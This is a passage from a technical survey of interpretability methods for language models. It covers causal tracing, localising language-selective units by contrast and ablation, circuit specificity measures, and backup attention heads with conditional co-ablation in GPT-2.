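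One reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that tracing shows where a fact's information is present during a run, while editing shows where a change in the weights can override that information. Because each layer adds to the same running total, a strong enough change in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. The tracing results can therefore be correct even though they don't predict where editing will work, but then a successful edit can't confirm them.

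Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A standard edit worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they optimised the edit for each set, random sets often did just as well as the chosen one, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the whole model. For five of 24 heads chosen at random, editing that head alone was enough. The same doubt applies to ROME, which also optimises the value it inserts, although ROME edits factual recall rather than truthfulness.

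### Retests with newer models

Researchers still rely on causal tracing, which *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes as a central framework for interpretability and knowledge editing. The width of the window is still a matter of judgement. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compares several sizes, after single-layer changes had only marginal effects, and uses a two-by-two window because it was large enough and a larger one might inflate the result. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses widths of two and four on models that read bar charts, and warns that a larger effect doesn't mean every layer in the window does the same work.

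Changing single layers instead of windows can produce no effect to interpret. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), changing one layer at a time had an average effect of about zero at every depth of LLaMA-2 13B. The processing could be spread over many layers, or local but undetectable with this test. The paper lists changing several consecutive layers together among the experiments needed to decide between these explanations.

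A broad effect also has more than one explanation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports causal tracing in Pythia-12B, where the probability of "Seattle" varied within groups of layers without a clear trend. The paper interprets this as redundancy, meaning that many layers hold similar information and recovering any one of them is roughly enough. But restoring running totals can produce the same flat pattern if one layer retrieves the fact and the following layers only pass it on.

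In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) examined the parts of a window of layers in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They hid the subject with the mask token from the model's training instead of adding noise. On their scale, 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

A window of ten layers gave two peaks at the subject's tokens, in layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. When they tested layers singly, only the attention in layer 0 stood out, and no MLP had an effect above about 0.03. They then restored different parts of the early block:

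| Restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| All of layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

The MLP in layer 0 contributes nothing, since recovery is just as good without it. The single effects of the other eight MLPs sum to at most about 0.24, but together they reach 0.781, so they are strongly superadditive. A ranking of single layers would have put all eight near the bottom. The attention in layer 0 and the group of eight MLPs are slightly subadditive, since their joint effect of 0.943 is less than the sum of their separate effects, 0.238 + 0.781. One window can therefore contain both kinds of interaction as well as a component that does nothing.

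Restoring the full state in either the early or the late block gave nearly complete recovery (0.946 and 1.012), so the two looked equally important. To test the late peak, Guo and colleagues restored one block while holding the other at its corrupted values. The early block's effect fell to 0.019 when the late block was held, but the late block still reached 1.012 when the early block was held. They concluded that the early layers retrieve the fact and the late layers carry it towards the answer.

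These layer numbers probably don't apply to GPT-2 XL. In LLaDA, attention in layer 0 brings the wording of the relation into the subject's position, which a GPT model can't do when the relation comes after the subject. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) also found that masked diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions. They still restored MLPs and attention ten layers at a time, because a single layer contributed too little to recover the answer.

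## Language-selective units: removing a set chosen by contrast

Neuroscientists find the brain regions behind an ability by comparing brain activity under two conditions, only one of which requires that ability. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models, then removed all the units it identified. These units can lie in any layer, so unlike choosing a window of layers, the method doesn't assume that parts that work together are neighbours.

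### The localiser in brains and in models

The comparison is called a functional localiser. For language, people in a scanner read sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) describes a version in which twelve words or non-words appear one at a time for 450 milliseconds each. One of the sentences is "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country".

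The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network, which lies mostly in the frontal and temporal parts of the left hemisphere. Scans show only that these areas are active during reading, but there is also evidence from brain damage. As AlKhamissi and colleagues summarise it, people with damage confined to these areas have severe problems with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and infer what others think. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) calls this account of the network somewhat controversial.

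AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, all twelve items long. At the last token, they recorded every entry in the list of numbers that each layer passes on, which is also what Mueller and colleagues counted as neurons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer, or 131,072 units. They scored each unit with Welch's t-test:

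t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the unit's activation on sentences, and m₂ and s₂ are the same for non-words. If a unit averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.4 on non-words, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6, its t is 9.3. Another unit has a difference five times as large, but its standard deviations are ten times as large, so its t is only 4.6. A unit with a small but consistent difference between sentences and non-words can therefore score higher than one with a large but erratic difference.

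The units with the highest t form the candidate region. In the Llama model, the top 1% is 1,310 units. This selection needs no trained probe, because the formula has no weights to fit and scores each unit independently. It also takes little compute, since the same 480 runs of the model score every unit.

At this stage the result is only a correlation. Sentences differ from non-words in grammar, meaning and the familiarity of the words, and a unit may respond to any of these. It may also respond without affecting the model's behaviour. Which units are selected also depends on the contrast. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found their agreement units with the same test, but they contrasted grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, which excludes units that respond equally to both.

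### Removing the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the removal test on ten models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units and compared the damage with that from equally large random sets, drawn three times from the remaining units. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding of text. Averaging the published scores over the ten models gives:

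| Units removed | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
| 0.125%, language-selective | 62.8 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| 1%, language-selective | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 |
| 1%, random | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |

BLiMP tests whether a model can identify the acceptable sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50. Removing the 1% of units selected for language therefore eliminates almost three-quarters of the models' lead over guessing. It also disrupts the text they generate. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still does so after a random 1% of its units are removed, but it repeats the word "fool" when its language units are removed.

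The models differ a lot in how many units they can lose before their scores drop. Removing just 46 units from Gemma 2B cut its SyntaxGym score from 80 to 38. Removing the same share from Llama 3.1 8B (163 units) did not lower its score, which fell to 54 only when 1% of units were removed. The t-scores rank the units but don't determine how many belong to the region.

The random sets show that the damage doesn't come from the number of units alone, although they are a weak comparison if most units matter little. They can't show that the selected units serve language in particular. Each unit is an entry in the running total, so removing it also deletes whatever earlier layers had added there, which may simply break the model by putting it in an unfamiliar internal state. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which disables parts of a model's weights to imitate language disorders,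 lists such states among its limitations.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units on new material and found that they were more active for sentences than for scrambled words, non-words, equations or computer code. But a unit can respond mainly to language and still be needed for other tasks. The researchers say that the human separation between language and thought is "not evident in LLMs", because a model without its language units can't understand a question and so fails at any task posed in words.

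### Specificity and double dissociation

Specificity is the degree to which removing a set harms the target behaviour and spares others. These invented accuracies show why a comparison with random units can't measure it:

| Units removed (invented numbers) | Grammar test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Random set | 89% | 79% |
| Set A | 55% | 78% |
| Set B | 87% | 50% |
| Set C | 50% | 45% |

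Removing set C does the most damage on the grammar test, but the arithmetic test shows that the model needs set C for both tasks. A researcher who ran only the grammar test would mistake set C for the best grammar region.

Removing set A harms grammar and spares arithmetic, so the set looks specific to grammar. Removing set B seriously damages arithmetic but leaves grammar almost intact, which rules out the possibility that the grammar test is simply more fragile and is the first to show any serious damage to the model. A pair of results like this, where each removal harms a different task and spares the other, is called a double dissociation.

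Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the network has separate parts for the two tasks. For example, 100 units could all contribute to both grammar and arithmetic. Unit 1 contributes 100 points to grammar and 1 to arithmetic, unit 2 contributes 99 and 2, and so on, up to unit 100 with 1 and 100. Removing units 1 to 20 lowers the grammar score by 36% and the arithmetic score by only 4%, and removing units 81 to 100 does the opposite. This is a clear double dissociation, although the units change gradually and there is no boundary between a grammar region and an arithmetic region.

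### Units for reasoning and social inference

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to find two other sets of units with localisers from neuroscience. For reasoning, they compared hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. Both kinds involve false information, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about someone's mind. They again tested ten models, this time all trained to follow instructions.

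The results were much less consistent than those for language. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, removing the top 1% of reasoning units lowered average accuracy from 37.5% to 34.3%, and removing random units lowered it to 35.7%. Two of the models already scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The researchers report specialised reasoning units in three models, in which they saw larger losses on harder questions. Their detailed scores don't clearly support this for one of the three, Phi-3.5-mini, which lost 14.0 points on the easiest questions and 4.6 on the hardest. Scores on hard questions have less room to fall, which may hide the pattern.

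For theory of mind, they found specialised units in four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing these units lowered accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 81.0% to 64.5% and did not change accuracy on true beliefs. Removing random units lowered accuracy on false beliefs to 76.6%. In Qwen2.5 3B, however, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on false beliefs only from 81.8% to 77.1%, while removing random units lowered it to 46.9%.

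A follow-up that shares two authors with the original study casts more doubt on these two localisers. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They set the top 1% of units to zero and, as controls, did the same to random units and to the least active units. Zeroing the selected units didn't reduce benchmark performance significantly more than zeroing the controls. On the mathematics test, zeroing the least active units did significantly more damage than zeroing the selected ones.

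On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units from the arithmetic localiser lowered scores more than removing the units from the theory-of-mind localiser, the opposite of what the specificity test should show if the localisers work. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using wider sets of stimuli, since their arithmetic localiser uses only addition and subtraction. Contrasting hard sums with easy ones may also be a problem, because a unit that helps with every sum can be equally active on both, and the localiser would then miss it.

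Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language units, so their results don't overturn the earlier finding about them. The two studies also scored models differently. Jamaa and colleagues scored the answers that the models wrote, while AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that had only lost the ability to answer in the right format would therefore do worse in the newer study.

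Brain researchers' evidence for a theory-of-mind region comes from more than one contrast. According to *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), economic games and stories about moral intent also activate the region. A set of units found with only twenty stories has not passed a comparable check.

### Later attempts at a double dissociation

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence for separate sets. It covers six models and 46 tasks, grouped into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Removing the neurons selected for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but affected tasks in the other three groups by less than 0.5%. Removing neurons selected for physical reasoning lowered performance within that group by 16.0%, about 3.9 times the effect on the other groups.

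The type of error also depended on which neurons were removed. Models without their language neurons made mistakes in grammar and word forms but mostly still reasoned well, while those without their physical-reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

AlKhamissi and colleagues did not see this separation. One possible reason is that the newer study looked at the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, so the models may have kept enough language ability to understand the questions. The results still do not prove that there are separate modules, because a ratio of 3.9 is less than half the ratio in the invented example of 100 units, where no boundary existed.

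*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models. It scored units with a formula similar to RelP's. Removing Chinese-selective units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing English-selective units didn't reliably hurt English more than Chinese.

The study also added the two differences together, and the total was significantly positive in all 17 models. A positive total is weaker evidence than a double dissociation, because it can occur even when removing the English set harms Chinese more than English. For example, if removing the Chinese set lowers the Chinese score by 10 points more than the English score, and removing the English set lowers the Chinese score by 2 points more than the English score, the total is 10 − 2 = 8. Which language appeared selective also depended on how the researchers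 measured a unit's importance.

Sets can also overlap when the functions are closely related. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but finds that the patterns behind different language disorders are highly entangled. Its method uses a classifier to guide the removals, so it isn't non-parametric in the sense of the 2022 proposal.

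### Measuring whether a set belongs to one task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured specificity directly by removing the sets found for other tasks. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, answering questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

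For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored all components and kept the top 10%. They call the set of components that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples the task's circuit. They scored components with RelP and with EAP-IG, a related method that averages the output's sensitivity over several points between two contrasting inputs. Neither method requires training. They repeated the analysis at two scales, using whole attention heads and MLPs (234 to 1,188 per model) and the inner units of the MLPs (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

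They then zeroed each set and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. Their measure of necessity includes a control, which is a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the task's set) / clean accuracy

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own set is removed, minus the average loss from removing the sets of the other five tasks. In the invented table, set A has a necessity for grammar of (89 − 55) / 90 = 0.38. If B is the only other set, the gap for grammar is 35 − 3 = 32 points. If the researcher had selected set C for both tasks, C's necessity for grammar would be higher, at 0.43, but the gap would be zero.

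Li and Subramani's averages over all models and tasks show the same contrast:

| Components | Scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The sets of heads and MLPs found with EAP-IG are necessary but almost completely unspecific, since removing another task's set does about as much harm as removing the task's own. The results are similar when activations are replaced with averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 points for these sets and 36.1 for the neurons.

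The sets of heads and MLPs are unspecific because they share so many members. On average, the EAP-IG sets for two different tasks share 56% of their combined components, while the sets that the two scoring methods produce for a single task overlap by only 23%. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the sets of all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLPs and three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

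For most tasks, removing only the components that a task doesn't share with another damages other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition is the exception. Removing its exclusive components eliminates 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

The neuron sets are more specific, but they describe less of what the model does on any one example. In the median case, a task's set covers 3.9% of the neurons that scored highly on an individual example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs (both with EAP-IG). For the name-completion task, removing the neuron set didn't change accuracy. A test on Gemma 2 2B, using features that a separate network had learned to extract, suggests this is because the features shared across examples represent the sentence template, while those that determine the name vary between examples.

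Specificity also depends on the size of the set and is rarely complete. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the EAP-IG gap shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on the colour and science questions by 55% to 72%. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26% to 31%.

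A researcher who calls a set the region "for" addition is claiming that addition fails without it, that it matters more for addition than for other tasks, and that roughly the same members matter from one sum to the next. The language units passed the comparison with random sets in all ten models. But AlKhamissi and colleagues did not run the language benchmarks after removing the reasoning or theory-of-mind units, so their results don't provide a specificity gap for language.

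## Backup heads in GPT-2: causes that appear only after others are removed

If a behaviour survives the removal of a set of components, the set may still be important, because other parts of the network may have taken over. This happens when GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence with the right name. Three attention heads normally supply the name, but removing them has little effect on the model's performance because other heads compensate. These backups are hard to detect by testing heads one at a time, but a researcher can find them by removing the first set and then testing everything else again.

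### Two rocks and one bottle

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of cause. In the version that Mueller takes from the philosopher David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause is present and wouldn't have happened without it. This test works badly when another cause would have produced the effect anyway. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect.

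Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock breaks nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps another from doing so.

Mueller expects preemption to be easier to find in a network than overdetermination. With preemption, a researcher can remove the components that earlier tests identified and check whether new ones start to matter. With overdetermination, testing one cause at a time reveals neither, so the researcher doesn't know what to remove first. Mueller adds that simple ablation would at least find the active cause in preemption, but that is only true if the backup is imperfect. If Billy's rock would break the bottle just as thoroughly, removing Suzy's doesn't change the outcome.

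Backup heads are an example of preemption. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect of its own.

### OR pairs and AND pairs

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these cases with logic gates. In their toy model, components A and B each output 1, or 0 when the researcher removes them, and a later component receives the sum x. An OR gate outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is 1 if at least one of them is present. An AND gate outputs max(0, x − 1), which is 1 only if both are. An ADDER gate passes on the sum, and there B outputs 1.5 so that the two differ. The table gives the drop in output after each removal:

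| Gate | Clean output | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

As in the earlier example of two neurons, single tests count the AND pair's effect twice and miss the OR pair. (How to share the credit between two substitutes is a separate problem.)

Greedy search has no score to guide it to the OR pair, A and B, because removing either one alone scores zero. Suppose a model has 1,000 components: the pair, a weak component worth 0.05, and 997 that do nothing. The search first tries removing each component alone and picks the weak one, the only one that scores above zero. In the next round, all 999 remaining candidates score zero. If the search picks one at random, it has a 2 in 999 chance of choosing A or B. Once it has one of them, removing the other scores a full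 point, so the search picks that next.

Running the search backwards is better, though still incomplete. The researcher starts with the whole model, goes through the components in some order, and leaves out each one whose removal changes nothing. Removing A changes nothing, so it stays out, but removing B as well lowers the score by a full point, so B is kept. Chen and colleagues explain that this finds one member of the pair, and that which one depends on the order of the search.

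### The name-movers and their backups

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this the indirect-object task, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In a 2023 paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that do it. Heads in earlier layers pass on information about the repeated name, John. Three name-mover heads near the end of the network then attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

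Wang and colleagues also found eight backup name-movers by removing the original three and seeing which heads' direct contribution to the answer increased. This kind of compensation is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* described it in language models in 2023, and a year later Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's list of numbers. Removing a head changes the scale, which changes the influence of everything that remains.

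Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the self-repair in this task again. Their measure is the margin, the raw score of "Mary" minus that of "John". In the intact model it averages 2.57, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 13 times as probable as "John". They set heads to zero and recorded how far the margin fell:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
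|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Effects are close to additive within each group, and the superadditivity comes from removing both groups together. Removing the backups has an effect of 0.30 when the primary heads are present and 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) when the primary heads have already been removed. If each group is treated as a single component, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For a random set of 11 heads, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the individual effects.

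The two groups only approximately form an OR relation. Removing either group alone has a small effect, and removing both still leaves a margin of 1.27, so the 11 heads don't account for all of the behaviour.

The margin can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because both would give these numbers. The difference is in what the backups do while the primary heads are working. In overdetermination they would contribute the same amount throughout. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin:

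| Heads | Intact model | Primary heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples when the primary heads are removed, so this is preemption. The size of the backups' output also rose gradually, by 3%, 8% and 15% as the researchers removed one, two and then three primary heads.

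The other 133 heads (last row) together push slightly towards "John" in the intact model and towards "Mary" after the removal. Their shift of about 1.2 is as large as that of the eight backups (about 1.1), so the named backups account for only about half of the compensation in this measure.

### How conditional co-ablation works

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) searches for backups to a set P of primary components, which the researcher supplies. It looks for other components whose effect grows when P is removed. It involves no training, so it is non-parametric.

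The researcher first removes each candidate head u from the intact model and records how the output changes. Then the researcher removes all of P, takes the resulting output as a new baseline, and removes each candidate again on top of P. The score is

growth(u) = size of u's effect with P removed − size of u's effect with P present.

A head that matters equally before and after other heads are removed scores zero, however important it is. A backup head scores high because it has almost no effect before the removal and a larger one after it.

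The "size" of an effect is the variance of the changes in raw scores across the whole vocabulary, not just the two names, with each word weighted by its probability in the clean run. If every word's score rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the size is zero. Because the size covers the whole vocabulary, a researcher can compute it without knowing the right answer or even what the task is.

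GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and excluding the three primary ones leaves 141 candidates. Scoring them takes 283 tests besides the clean run, two for each candidate and one for P alone. Trying every set of eight candidates would take about 3.2 trillion tests. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, the method took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Interactions of every order

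Removing P all at once also captures interactions that pairwise tests miss. Suppose that A, B and C are three substitutes, any one of which is enough. Removing one changes nothing, and neither does removing two, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three costs a full point. The remainder is a third-order interaction:

I(A, B, C) = E({A, B, C}) − E({A, B}) − E({A, C}) − E({B, C}) + E({A}) + E({B}) + E({C}).

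Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1. The same pattern of alternating signs defines interactions among four or more components. With these definitions, the joint effect of any set is exactly the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, counting a single effect as an interaction of order one:

E(S) = sum of I(T) over every non-empty subset T of S.

This is a standard result in combinatorics (Möbius inversion), and it doesn't assume that the network is linear. Gong and colleagues apply it to the effect of removing u after P has been removed, which is E(P ∪ {u}) − E(P). Every interaction that doesn't involve u appears in both terms and cancels, leaving u's single effect plus all the interactions between u and one or more members of P. Subtracting the single effect leaves only those interactions.

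If P is {A, B} and the candidate is C, the three substitutes give C's effect as 1 − 0 = 1 with P removed and 0 with P present. The researcher gets this change of 1 without testing C with A and C with B separately. Each member added to P doubles the number of interactions between C and P, but the number of tests stays the same.

The method gives only the sum of the interactions, so positive and negative ones can cancel. In GPT-2, interactions among three or more heads also contributed little to the search. A version that used only pairs of heads recovered the backups almost as well, although it took 567 tests instead of 283.

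The ranking also depends on defining size as the square of the effect. In made-up units, a dormant head whose effect goes from 0 to 1.5 has a growth of 1.5² = 2.25. An already important head whose effect goes from 3 to 3.5 has a growth of 3.5² − 3² = 3.25. The second head ranks higher, although its effect rose by only a third as much.

### Why tests on the intact model miss a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups look exactly like useless components until the primary set is gone. In a simplified version of their example, the output is

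q + (1 − q) × b,

where q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the activation of the backup. Another component, n, isn't connected to the output at all. Both b and n have an activation of 1.

In the intact model, the output is 1 + 0 × b = 1. Removing either b or n alone leaves it at 1. Small changes to b also have no effect, because the formula multiplies them by zero. The two components have the same activation, the same effect when removed alone and the same influence on the output under small changes, so any score based only on these three quantities is the same for both. Once the primary set is removed, the output is b. Removing b then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

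This limits rankings that start from single effects, like the one Mueller and colleagues used for agreement. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because single effects don't contain the missing information.

But the proof only covers what a researcher can measure about each component separately, and other evidence can identify backups in the intact model. In GPT-2, the backups attend to "Mary" about six times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups very well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the primary heads also works very well. However, researchers can only use attention patterns if they already know what the heads do, and they can only compare outputs if they know the primary set, which CoAx also requires.

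### How well the method recovers the backups

Gong and colleagues compared rankings using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one of the eight. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
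| Effect of removal after the primary heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions (CoAx) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's importance before and after removing the primary set. A ranking based only on tests after the removal mixes the backups with heads that were important all along. The result also holds, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97, when averages, activations from other prompts or random values are used instead of zeros.

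The ranking is less useful to a researcher than its AUC of 0.941 suggests, because only four of the eight backup heads are in the top eight and about six are in the top 20. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them raises the AUC to 0.984 and puts all eight in the top 20, probably because a ratio ranks heads that started near zero higher. Gong and colleagues keep subtraction as their default because it fits the decomposition into interactions and avoids dividing by very small numbers.

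The four unlisted heads in the top eight aren't necessarily mistakes, because much of the compensation comes from outside the known backups. To test the selected heads, Gong and colleagues removed the primary set and held the top eight at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they couldn't compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads, so the selected heads contribute some of the compensation. But holding eight heads chosen by the gradient-based score, none of them a known backup, lowered the margin by 1.36. A large drop in this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

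A second check supports CoAx less strongly than the researchers suggest. They compared the margin after removing the primary heads and CoAx's top eight with the margin after removing the primary heads and the known backups. The two margins differed by 0.99 on average, which they describe as a close match, but this is only a modest improvement on the difference of 1.24 for random sets of eight heads. The match was better for the model's full output, where the distance was 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for random heads.

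### Choosing the first set

The main limitation of CoAx is that it finds what replaces the primary heads, but someone has to supply the set of primary heads first. For GPT-2, earlier researchers had already found this set.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primary name-movers in the damage they did to the margin, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network. With these sets as P, the AUC on two new groups of prompts was 0.397 and 0.405, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the primary name-movers. Disturbing the model to the same degree therefore doesn't bring out the backups.

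Leaving out correct heads does less harm than including wrong ones. With only one of the three primary heads, the AUC was still 0.94. Adding one wrong head to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. When a researcher is unsure about a head, it is therefore safer to leave it out.

Layer normalisation doesn't explain why the backups stand out. Removing P rescales everything that comes later, which could in principle produce the same pattern. But when the researchers fixed the scale at its value in the clean run, the backups kept about 80% of their growth while other heads lost theirs, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

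The main result is somewhat circular because the eight labels come from an experiment that also removed the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five dormant heads, based on attention patterns and contributions in the intact model. Three of the five were among the original eight, and CoAx recovered the second list with an AUC of 0.983.

The evidence is weaker outside this task, where there are no known backup heads to check against. The researchers compared CoAx's scores with a direct measure of how much repair each head does, for four kinds of primary heads in GPT-2 small. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 comparisons but averaged only 0.12.

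They also tested eight other models on repeating sequences of random tokens. They first removed the four strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, and then ten more heads chosen by CoAx. In all eight models, removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads. In three of the models, choosing the ten by their individual effects in the intact model did more damage than choosing them by CoAx. Averaged over model families, heads chosen by the best gradient-based score from the intact model did 6.86 times the damage of random heads, slightly more than CoAx's 6.70. The backups for this task may be less dormant, in which case ordinary tests can already find them.

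### Removing and restoring in the same search

Chen and colleagues look for backup components without starting from a known primary set. They combine noising (patching a clean run with activations from a contrasting input) with denoising (restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, as in causal tracing). Noising finds both members of an AND pair, denoising finds both members of an OR pair, and either method finds components whose effects add up.

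For each connection between two components, the combined method adds the effect of corrupting it in a clean run (noising) to the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising). This takes about twice as many tests as noising alone. Comparing the two sets of results also classifies the connections. Those found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both are ADDERs.

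Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task and two others. On the indirect-object task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output.

These gates might be examples of the overdetermination that Mueller had not yet seen in large models. But GPT-2 small is very small by current standards, and the test doesn't show whether one input suppresses another.

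Circuits from the combined method were more complete than those from noising alone, in that removing them damaged the model's performance more than removing noising-only circuits with the same number of connections. The combined method's circuits also varied less between runs. In greedy searches for circuits of 5,000 connections on the indirect-object task, two noising-only runs differed by an average of 127 more connections than two runs of the combined method.

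When the researchers kept only the circuit and corrupted everything else, the two approaches performed about equally well. A circuit needs only one member of each OR pair to reproduce the behaviour, so finding the other doesn't improve the result of this test. Chen and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the benefit of a complete circuit is mostly theoretical so far.

The classification depends on where the researcher cuts off each list. If the noising list is much longer, some ordinary ADDER connections will appear only there and be mistaken for parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues reduced such errors in their tests by keeping the lists the same length, but it is still an assumption that the lists should be equally long.

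Preemption is a harder problem for denoising, which restores the activation a component had in the clean run, because a preempted backup is partly dormant in that run. In GPT-2, denoising the backup name-movers would restore only the 0.57 they contribute to the margin in the clean run, not the 1.68 they contribute when the primary heads are missing. The toy gates don't include this case, because A and B always output the same values unless the researcher removes them. Denoising should work well for overdetermination and less well for backups that change their output, which are the ones CoAx is meant to find.

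### A search that found no backup

Self-repair doesn't protect every behaviour. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a person such as "engineer" is likely, while "The bridge was flooded by the" fits an inanimate noun such as "storm". They looked for the connections responsible for this choice in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

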